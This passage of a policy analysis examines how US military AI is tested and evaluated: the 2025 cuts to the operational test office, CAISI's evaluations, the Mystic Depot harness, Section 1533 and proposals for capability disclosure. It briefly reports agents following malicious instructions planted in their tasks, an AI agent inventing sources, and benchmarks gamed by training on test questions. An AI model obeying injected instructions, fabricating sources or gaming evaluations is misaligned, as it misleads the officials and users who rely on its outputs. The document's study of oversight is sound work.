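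The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns against cuts to the office, cites the histories of two troubled weapons. The M-16 rifle jammed in Vietnam, partly because the Army had changed the propellant in its ammunition. The Army also ordered DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun, into production before testing it enough under realistic conditions. The defence secretary cancelled DIVAD in 1985, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion, because operational tests showed too little improvement over existing weapons.

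The law gives the Director access to the department's test records and the right to take concerns to the defence secretary without anyone else's permission. The Director also approves operational test plans for the programmes the office oversees. A major weapon programme cannot move into full production until the Director has reported on its tests to the secretary and Congress, but the report need not be favourable.

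That last power suits missiles better than software, because a language model has no production line and a force can give it to 100,000 people in an update. The Director can choose to oversee other programmes, including software, but a targeting platform may never reach the stage at which the law requires officials to wait for a report, as they must for a new missile.

If the Director's report to Congress is classified or otherwise restricted, the law also requires an unclassified version at the same time. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) argues that Congress has always intended this and that the Pentagon has understood it for over 40 years. The requirement matters for AI because outside researchers can rarely test the military version of a system themselves.

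### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times (2025), so the new total of 46 was just under half its previous size. DefenseScoop reports that the order also ended contractor support within seven days.

In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Even at $250,000 each, the 48 lost posts would save only $12 million a year, so most of the savings must come from elsewhere, presumably from contractors and the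 work they did.

There is a reasonable case for some reduction, because the services already run the trials and a second team watching them can duplicate work and add meetings. Critics reply that Congress created the second team because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled faster AI adoption without the checks that had existed since the 1980s.

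GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) provides the best evidence on this dispute because GAO examined the office after the cuts. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO concluded that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if these limits continued.

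The effect on AI testing could go beyond the loss of staff. About half as many people must now extend the office's AI testing manual to cover generative AI while overseeing everything else, and the proposed budget cut would leave them less money for this work.

### What CAISI's tests measure

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that develops measurement methods. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025.

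CAISI is more independent of a military AI programme than anyone in the Pentagon, because it does not buy or use the system and is not responsible for its schedule. But it depends on developers' cooperation for access to closed models, and its voluntary agreements with them give it no power to stop a release or a military deployment.

CAISI's national-security testing is also mainly about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, which is a different question from the one an authorising official faces. A model that gives no useful help with any of these could still label a school as a barracks. A model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities would worry CAISI, but a military cyber unit might want it for that ability.

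Some of CAISI's work is closer to military use. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download and test these models without the company's permission. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That is a good reason to test any military agent for the same weakness. The evaluation does not show how often an agent would follow a false order hidden in an intelligence report, which depends on the agent's tools, permissions and safeguards.

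An official could therefore use a CAISI result to reject a model with a serious known weakness, or to add to the list of behaviours to test. However, a good result is not evidence that the model can do the job.

### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, asked companies for a standard way to test AI systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, called Mystic Depot. The two organisations wanted an evaluation harness, software that connects to a model, gives it tasks and scores the answers. They also wanted benchmarks based on the government's own work.

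The harness must compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, measuring workload and usability as well as mission performance. It must also simulate poor network connections, run automated attacks on the model and monitor it over time. It must work on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. Peck, writing in Military Times, reports that decision-makers must be able to understand the results and act on them, and that the design must not favour any vendor.

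ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that companies should use open models to set a baseline, so that officials don't overrate a high score. If an open model gets 88 percent on a benchmark, a vendor's 90 percent may only show that the benchmark is easy.

The benchmarks must also be hard to game, for example by training a model on the test questions. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, but its developer has obtained 300 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions and trained it to answer those perfectly. It would score 79 percent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70) but be no better at the work. The government would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, especially if it used the same benchmark for many programmes.

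Mystic Depot would shift some control over access from vendors to the government, and its request covers much of what a sound trial needs. But the harness would not make the evaluators independent. A programme office could still choose the easiest relevant benchmark or set a low pass mark. The request also allows one company to build a test that its own partners or customers must pass, so someone would have to check the benchmark for favouritism.

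Companies had less than two weeks, until 24 March, to respond. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's procedures, such a request "may result" in an award. Companies first submit a short brief and give a pitch, and the unit can then invite a full proposal if it has the money. No Mystic Depot contract appears to have been announced as of October 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had proposed a similar shift towards testing led by the Pentagon. It built on a pilot project that the Pentagon launched in February 2024 with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Under the proposal, vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before they could win a contract, so officials would have the results while they still had other options. The Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would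 also attack the models to find weaknesses. Because the Pentagon created that cell to speed up the adoption of generative AI, the testers would work for an office with an interest in getting the models into use.

### The responsible-AI office

The Responsible AI Division, the Pentagon's main office for responsible AI, has the same conflict. Officials told GAO that its task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. If a system does badly in testing, the division has to choose between rigorous assessment and faster adoption.

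The division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley. That office reported directly to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose predecessors oversaw operational testing before Congress created a separate Director. A defence official said the move would not create "additional review layers", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The office sets AI policy for many programmes that the Director does not oversee, but it does not replace the Director.

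Based on figures in GAO's October 2026 report, each of the division's three staff had 126 reported uses of AI to support in February. The office was meant to have 10 staff. They do not review every use themselves, but they cannot give much help to all of them.

In 2022 the Pentagon set out 64 tasks for putting its responsible-AI principles into practice. Oliverio reports that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The council where the services and agencies discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the 10 organisations surveyed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have helped to solve. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, another lapse could lead different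 parts of the department to interpret the same guidance differently.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. According to KJZZ, a GAO representative said neither change had happened by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the officials' statement about the vacancies is more worrying than the lack of progress by that date.

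These findings concern staffing and procedure. GAO did not test any systems, so the findings do not show that any particular one is unsafe. But in the same survey, six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, and those teams have few specialists to ask for help. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to set up a separate team to assess AI models.

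### Clearances, delay and capture

The Pentagon can reasonably object that outsiders cannot test a targeting tool properly. Much of the imagery and many of the target records are secret, and an evaluator who has never worked in a targeting cell may not know which errors matter. Such an evaluator might count a missed fuel truck the same as a missed missile launcher, which an analyst would consider much worse.

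This argument weighs strongly against relying on outsiders alone, but it gives only weak support for leaving evaluation to the programme office, because the Director's staff can have both clearances and military experience without being responsible for the programme's schedule. People without clearances can also design the trial and check the statistical method while cleared staff run the trial on the real data. Even if outsiders receive clearances, the Pentagon decides who gets them, so it can exclude an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

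Operational experience can also mislead evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Pentagon research programme in which test pilots supervised AI that flew a fighter aircraft. The pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. An evaluation team made up only of pilots might have blamed the software for these interventions.

Delay is a serious objection under a policy that aims to field new frontier models within 30 days. The trial itself may take little more than a working day. In the earlier example, 40 analysts each judged 100 buildings, which at five minutes per building would take each analyst a little over eight hours. The analysts with and without the tool could work at the same time. Most of the delay would come from confirming what several hundred buildings are used for, finding trained analysts and connecting the tool. A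 force could do most of this before the next model arrived and reuse the same arrangements.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon had identified modernising its test methods as a crucial part of getting equipment to troops sooner. Cutting evaluators works against that goal if the remaining ones have more programmes than they can handle. But some evidence, such as a year of silent running for a missile-warning system, takes the same time to gather however many people are available.

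Independent bodies can also come under the influence of the organisations they evaluate, a problem political scientists call capture. An evaluator that relies on a company for early access may soften a report to keep that access. A government tester may hope to work for the company later. Being outside the government does not guarantee independence, because an outside firm can have a stronger financial interest in pleasing the programme office than a salaried government engineer does.

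A force can reduce these pressures by paying evaluators from a fund that neither the developer nor the programme office controls, and by agreeing before the test who will receive the results. A second evaluator with different funding would also help, but less so if both used the same benchmark, because they would miss the same faults. The possibility of capture is a good reason to ask the four questions about every evaluator, but it does not justify relying on the developer, who certainly has an interest in the result.

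An evaluator can also be weakened without interference in its findings. Hegseth cut the staff of the Director's office by about half, though the office kept its legal powers and its right to report to Congress.

### A buyer's own capacity to test

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that legal obligations and policy commitments require governments buying military AI to "maintain independent capacity to test supplier claims". Buyers also have to question whether they need the system at all and make clear who is responsible for each decision.

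The study drew on official documents, existing research, interviews and a closed workshop. Its researchers found it difficult to establish how governments were carrying out their commitments on responsible AI while speeding up their purchases. The conclusion is therefore about what buyers should be able to do, and is not evidence that many of them can.

The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish their expectations in advance, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. A supplier who knows the buyer will check performance at night can collect night images from the start instead of fixing the model later. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that commercial secrecy, opaque models and a shortage of technical skill will make this difficult.

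"Independent" here means independent of the supplier. A programme office with its own engineers could meet that standard and still have reasons to want the system to pass, so someone outside the office would also need to see the results.

A small organisation can check a supplier's claim. Suppose a supplier says that its tool identifies the use of a building correctly 95 percent of the time. The buyer tests it on 100 buildings whose use the buyer has confirmed but never disclosed to the supplier, and the tool gets 88 right. If the tool were 95 percent accurate on buildings like these, it would get 88 or fewer right in less than one in 200 such tests. The supplier might reply, perhaps correctly, that the buyer picked unusually difficult buildings. But if those buildings are typical of the places where the force plans to use the tool, the 95 percent figure is the wrong one to give the official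 who has to approve it.

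## Proposals for compulsory disclosure and evaluation before authorisation

Several proposals would require developers to report what their systems can do, or require armed forces to evaluate systems more thoroughly before using them. Buyers can check a claim, such as 95 percent accuracy, only if the supplier makes one. Most of the proposals would help narrow the gap between the tasks a mission approval covers and the full range of tasks a system can do. Congress has already enacted part of the idea, but its law sets no pass mark and does not stop a force from fielding an unassessed system.

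### What developers would report, and to whom

Capability disclosure is a developer's report to a buyer, evaluator or authority of what its system can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. For a targeting tool, a useful report would cover:

- Abilities: what the developer has found the system can do, including things the buyer did not ask for, such as identifying the author of an anonymous post.
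- Tests: every test the developer ran, with the version, the number of trials and all the scores.
- Failures: the conditions in which the system does badly, and whether it gives any sign of this to the user.
- Data: which places and dates the training data cover, and whether they include any of the buyer's test material.
- Changes: what the developer has altered since the tests, with a duty to report later alterations.

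An evaluator needs almost all of the disclosed material, including the raw results, to repeat the tests. A commander needs about a page that states the tool's approved use, its error rate in conditions like the current ones, and the signs that it is going wrong. Members of Congress are unlikely to study a detector's error rates, but they can ask who evaluated it and whether anyone waived a required step. Allied officers who share a picture of the battlefield need to know which entries came from AI and what mistakes the AI tends to make, even if they don't know how the sensors work.

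Disclosure to rival states is harder, because an enemy that knew when a government's satellites miss launches could plan an attack around those conditions. But a rival that knows nothing may assume the worst. Su and colleagues warn that a nuclear-armed state that fears falling behind in AI may adopt a policy of launching on warning, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. One compromise is to publish the testing procedure and keep the results secret. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts recommended something close to this in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

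### Why somebody has to check the reports

Suppose one system in five has a serious weakness, and developers report 60 percent of these weaknesses. Out of 100 systems, 80 have no weakness and eight have an unreported one, so a system with a clean report still has a 9 percent chance of being weak (8 out of 88). If developers report only 10 percent of weaknesses, the chance is 18 percent, hardly better than the 20 percent a buyer would have assumed without a report. If the system then passes an independent test that finds four out of five weaknesses, the chance falls from 18 percent to about 4 percent.

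A company that never tested its model on stale database records can truthfully report that it knows of no failures there. A rule that requires only disclosure gives developers a reason to test less, because they will then have fewer failures to report. The rule therefore also has to specify some of the tests.

Secrecy limits what developers can report. A company without the right clearances may not know that an intelligence cell uses its model to rank targets, and government testers who find a fault in that use may not be allowed to tell the company. Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a full account of the training data would help competitors. A supplier may also fear losing the contract to a rival that reported fewer faults because it tested less.

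Fear of exposing weaknesses is partly justified on military grounds too. A file listing the paint patterns that fool a ship detector would be useful to an enemy navy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Evaluators could keep the most dangerous details in a separate file that few people can read, but the official who signs the authorisation would need access to it.

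For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about a system for reporting dangerous AI abilities, and many independently complained that existing definitions were too loose. Loose definitions may also lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they doubt that the law protects them when they report. A military rule could avoid some of this by naming the tasks it covers, such as judging whether an attack is under way.

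### Section 1533 and its deadlines

The closest American law to compulsory evaluation of military AI is Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. This annual act sets defence policy, and the 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025. The section requires the defence secretary to create a team that will write one assessment framework for the whole Pentagon. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. It must also say how long a validation lasts, and how the Pentagon can use assessments by other agencies. The main dates are:

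- 1 June 2026: the team is in place.
- 1 January 2027: the secretary has named lead organisations for AI in particular fields.
- 1 June 2027: the framework is complete.
- 1 January 2028: the Pentagon has assessed all its major AI systems.
- 31 December 2030: the team closes, and an office that the secretary must name by that June takes over its duties.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon met the first deadline, because the law requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but no public announcement. Section 1535, which required a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, has a similar problem. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign of the committee by 30 June, though they note that the Pentagon did not have to announce it.

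A "major" system must have at least 500 users in the Pentagon each year, support the department's work, and be part of an important information system or materially affect one. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, meets the user threshold. A missile-warning tool used by 60 officers would not, although its mistakes could matter far more. A target-ranking agent built by one intelligence cell might also fall below the threshold, unless the Pentagon counted it as part of the larger platform. Basumallik and colleagues make the general point that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

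The section does not require the Pentagon to withdraw a system that performs badly, or to wait for an assessment before fielding a new one. A platform that changed its language model every six months would go through about four models between the act's passage and the January 2028 deadline. The chief digital and AI officer, whose office also promotes AI adoption, leads the team. The listed members do not include the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, though the secretary may add other offices.

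The team must develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving individual uses of AI models, and match the level of assessment to "ultimate use case-based risk". This process could be more useful than the assessments. If it applied whenever staff found a new use for an approved model, somebody would have to consider target ranking before the intelligence cell began relying on it. The law lets the team decide how strict the process will be.

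### Public models on classified networks

Section 6603 of the same act requires the intelligence agencies' AI policies to cover, as far as possible, publicly available models run in classified settings. The chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, or another official chosen by the Director of National Intelligence, must set testing standards "in proportion to risk". The standards must cover performance, safety, lawfulness and several other qualities across common uses, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. The named uses are machine translation and object detection and recognition. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include judging an attack or ranking targets.

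The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test a model before they acquire it, which would help them keep their test questions from the company. But the section does not explicitly require such testing before every purchase, and it sets no deadline. It binds only the intelligence agencies, so an imagery agency might test a model under these standards while a combatant command's targeting staff used the same model without applying them.

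Other sections of the act protect parts of the evaluation process. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber testing teams that support operational tests unless he gives Congress a formal certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1061 requires written notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons directive. This requirement does not cover software outside the directive, which probably includes most targeting platforms.

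### The act for 2027

The House and Senate have taken different approaches to the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. The House bill, passed on 22 July 2026, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities during development, testing, purchase and use, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such a programme could reveal how a system fails once real staff depend on it, which disclosure before authorisation cannot do. The House committee's version also had a framework to speed up the security authorisation and use of AI models, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports.

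The Senate committee's draft would put the autonomous weapons review into law. It also includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether these would survive. They also report that the House committee's version would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for using force with autonomous or "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems. Read broadly, that wording could include a targeting platform that only makes recommendations.

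Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on 14 July over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. By December its prospects looked better, and Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders expected to release a negotiated text within days. Her report did not cover what that text would require for testing military AI.

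### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before his memorandum on national security AI. It gave several agencies until 1 August to create a secret process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

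Participation is voluntary under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which states that nothing in the relevant part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service says coverage could be patchy if major developers stay out, the agencies define covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has used stronger measures elsewhere, including requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

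Like CAISI's tests, these cyber measurements would not show whether a model is good at decision support, even if every developer took part. The order could still give military evaluators more time. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting frontier models, so 30 days of early access could double the time for testing. For this to help, military evaluators would need access to the model, and the access agreements would have to allow tests of military tasks as well as cyber tests.

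### Five proposals compared

The table compares the five proposals by who would act, when, and with what power to refuse a system.

| Proposal | Who would act | When | Compulsory? | Power to refuse | Warning or decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Before purchase and during targeting | Yes, if the Pentagon adopts it | Through legal review and purchasing standards | Decision support |
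| CNAS | Governments | Throughout a system's life | No | None | Decision support and strategic command |
| Federation of American Scientists | Nuclear and defence agencies | When considering AI for nuclear systems | Guidance only | None stated | Both |
| Su and colleagues | Mainly nuclear-armed states | No fixed date | No | None | Both |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Developers, other finders and a government coordinator | When someone finds a dangerous ability | Partly | None stated | Neither specifically |

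Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, come closest to proposing a compulsory regime for decision-support software. They would require a legal review of this software and bring it under the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that used AI to choose targets or recommend lethal force. Suppliers might have to declare the limits of what anyone can learn about a model's reasoning. They also call for more money for testing now, before the Section 1533 team finishes its framework.

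The proposals would also require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. At the pace of the Iran campaign, this would take a lot of staff time. If there were four stages and each review took five minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work. Twenty analysts would each have to work almost 17 hours to finish in a day, so the force would need more analysts or fewer targets. But the reviews could not be much shorter, because somebody would need at least about five minutes to look for a recent image and notice a school.

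The Federation of American Scientists focuses its proposal on nuclear systems. Five bodies would write a framework for assessing AI risks, including Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Strategic Command and the chief digital and AI officer would then apply it. DARPA and the AI officer's office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials approve trade-offs in nuclear programmes, so that people who understand AI failures could take part before the Council commits to a design. However, the plan still needs an outside evaluator, because Strategic Command would help write the framework, apply it and use the systems.

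The other proposals are weaker as rules but broader in scope. The 22 practices that CNAS summarises came from nearly two years of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts and are not binding. They include searching for hazards before a system moves to a new setting and planning how to prevent catastrophic errors in strategic command systems. The experts also agreed that governments should follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, which means pausing for review when the effects of a new system are unknown or disputed. Their agreement is notable, but following the principle could require delaying a weapon, which is harder than agreeing to the principle.

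Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and which nuclear functions need human oversight. They also call for principles on reliability testing, backed by safety standards and oversight mechanisms. A government could not force a rival to accept any of this, and its domestic laws do not apply to the rival's warning system, although a false alarm there could be as dangerous as one in its own.

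O'Brien and colleagues model their plan on cybersecurity, where researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. Developers and independent researchers would report dangerous AI abilities to a government coordinator, who would pass important reports to the agencies able to respond. The plan asks Congress to strengthen reporting requirements and assumes that adequate evaluation methods exist. Its "early warning" refers to AI abilities rather than missiles, but the reporting channel would also suit a targeting platform. An analyst who found that an AI agent had invented sources could report it to someone who knew which other units used the same model. The plan drew on a reporting requirement for developers in a 2023 executive order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the plan would now need a new legal basis.

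None of the five proposals clearly gives an independent evaluator the power to stop a deployment. One argument for withholding that power is that an evaluator is not accountable for the soldiers who go without the tool. Alternatively, the authorising official could overrule the evaluator but would have to send written reasons to a superior and to Congress. The official would then remain responsible for the decision but could not quietly ignore a bad result.

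### An illustration of a complete procedure

The following illustrative procedure combines parts of the laws and proposals above. No government has adopted it, and the numbers in it are invented.

1. Tier by consequence. An official outside the programme asks how many people an error could kill, how soon anyone would notice it and whether anyone could undo it. The answers place the use in a high, middle or low tier.
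2. Disclose. The developer reports the system's abilities, tests, failures, data and changes, with more detail for a higher tier.
3. Evaluate independently. In the high tier, people with no stake in the programme test the actual installation with its users. In the low tier, the programme office can run the tests while an outsider checks a sample.
4. Authorise for a bounded use. The official names the task, configuration and users, and records what nobody has tested.
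5. Set an expiry date and triggers for new tests, such as a new model, data source or use.
6. Record waivers. Anyone who skips a step writes down the reason, the risk, an end date and the name of the person responsible.

Tiers are necessary because there are too many systems to evaluate them all fully. Suppose five evaluators need three months for each high-tier use, so one team can finish four in a year. If one in 10 of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses belonged in that tier, evaluating those uses within a year would take 10 teams, or 50 people. That is slightly more than the staff left in the Director's office after the 2025 cuts. Evaluating every use to the same depth would take about 475 people.

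The tiers would also give programme offices an incentive to call a dangerous use harmless, so an office should not choose its own tier. Nor should the tier depend on the number of users, because few people operate a missile-warning system.

### A warning aid and a logistics aid

A hypothetical warning aid ranks satellite detections so that crews know which to examine first, while the existing sensors and software work as before. A second hypothetical tool, for logistics, suggests how many spare parts to send to each base, and a supply officer approves the order.

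| Step | Warning aid | Logistics aid |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | High | Low |
| Disclosure | Full, including the dates of all satellite data used in training | Short report with error rates and data sources |
| Evaluation | Old recordings, a year of silent running, crew exercises and deliberate faults | 200 past orders, with an outside check |
| Authorised use | Ordering events for review | Routine peacetime supply |
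| Expiry | One year | Two years |
| Triggers for new tests | New model or sensor, or crews neglecting low-ranked events | New model, wartime use, or use in combat planning |

The evaluators would first insert faults into the warning aid to check that a broken ranking cannot hide an event from the crew or change an existing warning. In exercises, they would put a simulated attack near the bottom of the list and measure how long the crew took to find it. If crews took much longer with the ranking than without it, the official should refuse to authorise the tool, even if its rankings were usually excellent.

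After a year of silent running and a year in service, the model would be at least two years old when its authorisation expired. This conflicts sharply with the Pentagon's 30-day target. But waiting does little harm here, because the existing warning system does the same work in the meantime and the new tool only changes the order in which crews look at events.

For the logistics aid, suppose the programme office replays 200 past orders and finds that the tool would have sent too few parts in six of them. The measured error rate is 3 percent, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be about 6 percent. A base with 10 days of spare parts would usually notice a shortage in time to order more. The official could reasonably authorise the tool within a few weeks and ask supply officers to report every shortage.

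The logistics aid could still become dangerous if staff used it for something else. A planner might ask which brigade will have enough working vehicles to attack next week, and a wrong answer could send soldiers into battle without transport. The authorisation should therefore lapse for that question, even though the software has not changed. The force would have to examine records of what users ask, because a planner in a hurry is unlikely to report a new use.

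### What delay costs

The Pentagon's January strategy takes the position that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. Whether that is right depends on the tool. Let b be the number of lives a tool would save each month, d the months that evaluation takes, q the chance that the tool has a serious fault, c the chance that evaluators would find it, and H the number of people the fault would kill before anyone noticed. Evaluation before use saves more lives than it costs when:

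q × c × H > b × d

Compulsory evaluation is most valuable where errors would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a targeting aid would save two lives a month and evaluating it takes three months, so six lives are lost to the delay. If there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that would kill 100 people, and evaluators would find it 80 percent of the time, evaluation saves eight lives on average, more than the delay loses. If staff would notice the fault after 20 deaths, evaluation saves only 1.6 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses.

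Nobody knows these numbers well before testing, and a programme office will tend to overestimate the benefits. A force can also reduce the harm from waiting by using the tool for a safer task during the evaluation. For example, analysts could use it to look for mistakes in existing target lists before anyone allowed it to propose new targets.

### Rivals who do not wait

A government that evaluates its systems may face an enemy that does not, and that enemy could field better models sooner and learn from using them in combat. The objection is serious for targeting, where a faster force may destroy the other side's weapons first. The agreement among experts from rival countries does not answer it, because their governments do not have to follow the experts' recommendations.

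The objection is weaker for missile warning. If a rival trusts an untested warning system, both countries have more reason to avoid false alarms, since either could start a war by mistake. The rival's decision does not make it safer for the United States to trust an untested system too. Careful evaluation can also be a military advantage if it finds weaknesses that an enemy would otherwise exploit, but it has to finish while the tool is still useful.

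### Urgent need in wartime

In a war, a commander may need a tool that has not been through the full procedure. A rule without exceptions would probably fail, because commanders would ignore it when lives depended on speed. The autonomous weapons directive allows waivers in such cases, and Section 1061 gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress about each one. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and how long the waiver should last.

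The air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, so a waiver signed on its first day could have reached Congress on day 30, when most of the campaign was over. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also does not have to send an update if a waiver runs past its expected end. They suggest requiring updates for extended and open-ended waivers.

Decision-support software would need a separate waiver rule. The rule could require notice within three days, a short test against known errors before use, and automatic expiry of the waiver after 60 days. Someone would have to evaluate the tool while it was in service, and the evidence should improve quickly because the force would be using it every day. Renewing the waiver without new evidence would turn an exception for urgent need into a routine way of avoiding the procedure.

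### Paper compliance

Compulsory rules can produce completed forms without useful evidence. A developer could fill in every field of a disclosure report with statements too general to be wrong, and an official with 40 reports to read might approve them all. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI could become a box-ticking exercise. Section 1533 could fail in a similar way, since the Pentagon could assess every major system by 2028 against standards low enough for all of them to pass.

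Random checks would make this harder. Suppose a developer's report makes 100 testable claims, and 10 of them are false. An evaluator who tests 10 at random has about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, and testing 20 raises the chance to about 90 percent. These figures assume that each test reliably exposes a false claim, which is realistic for a claim about a detection rate but less so for one about how an agent behaves over a long task.

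The evaluators would also need to choose which claims to check after receiving the report, so that the developer could not prepare only those. A false claim should lead to a wider check and, if the developer knew it was false, a penalty. A developer should not lose the contract solely for reporting a failure in its system, because developers would then report fewer failures.
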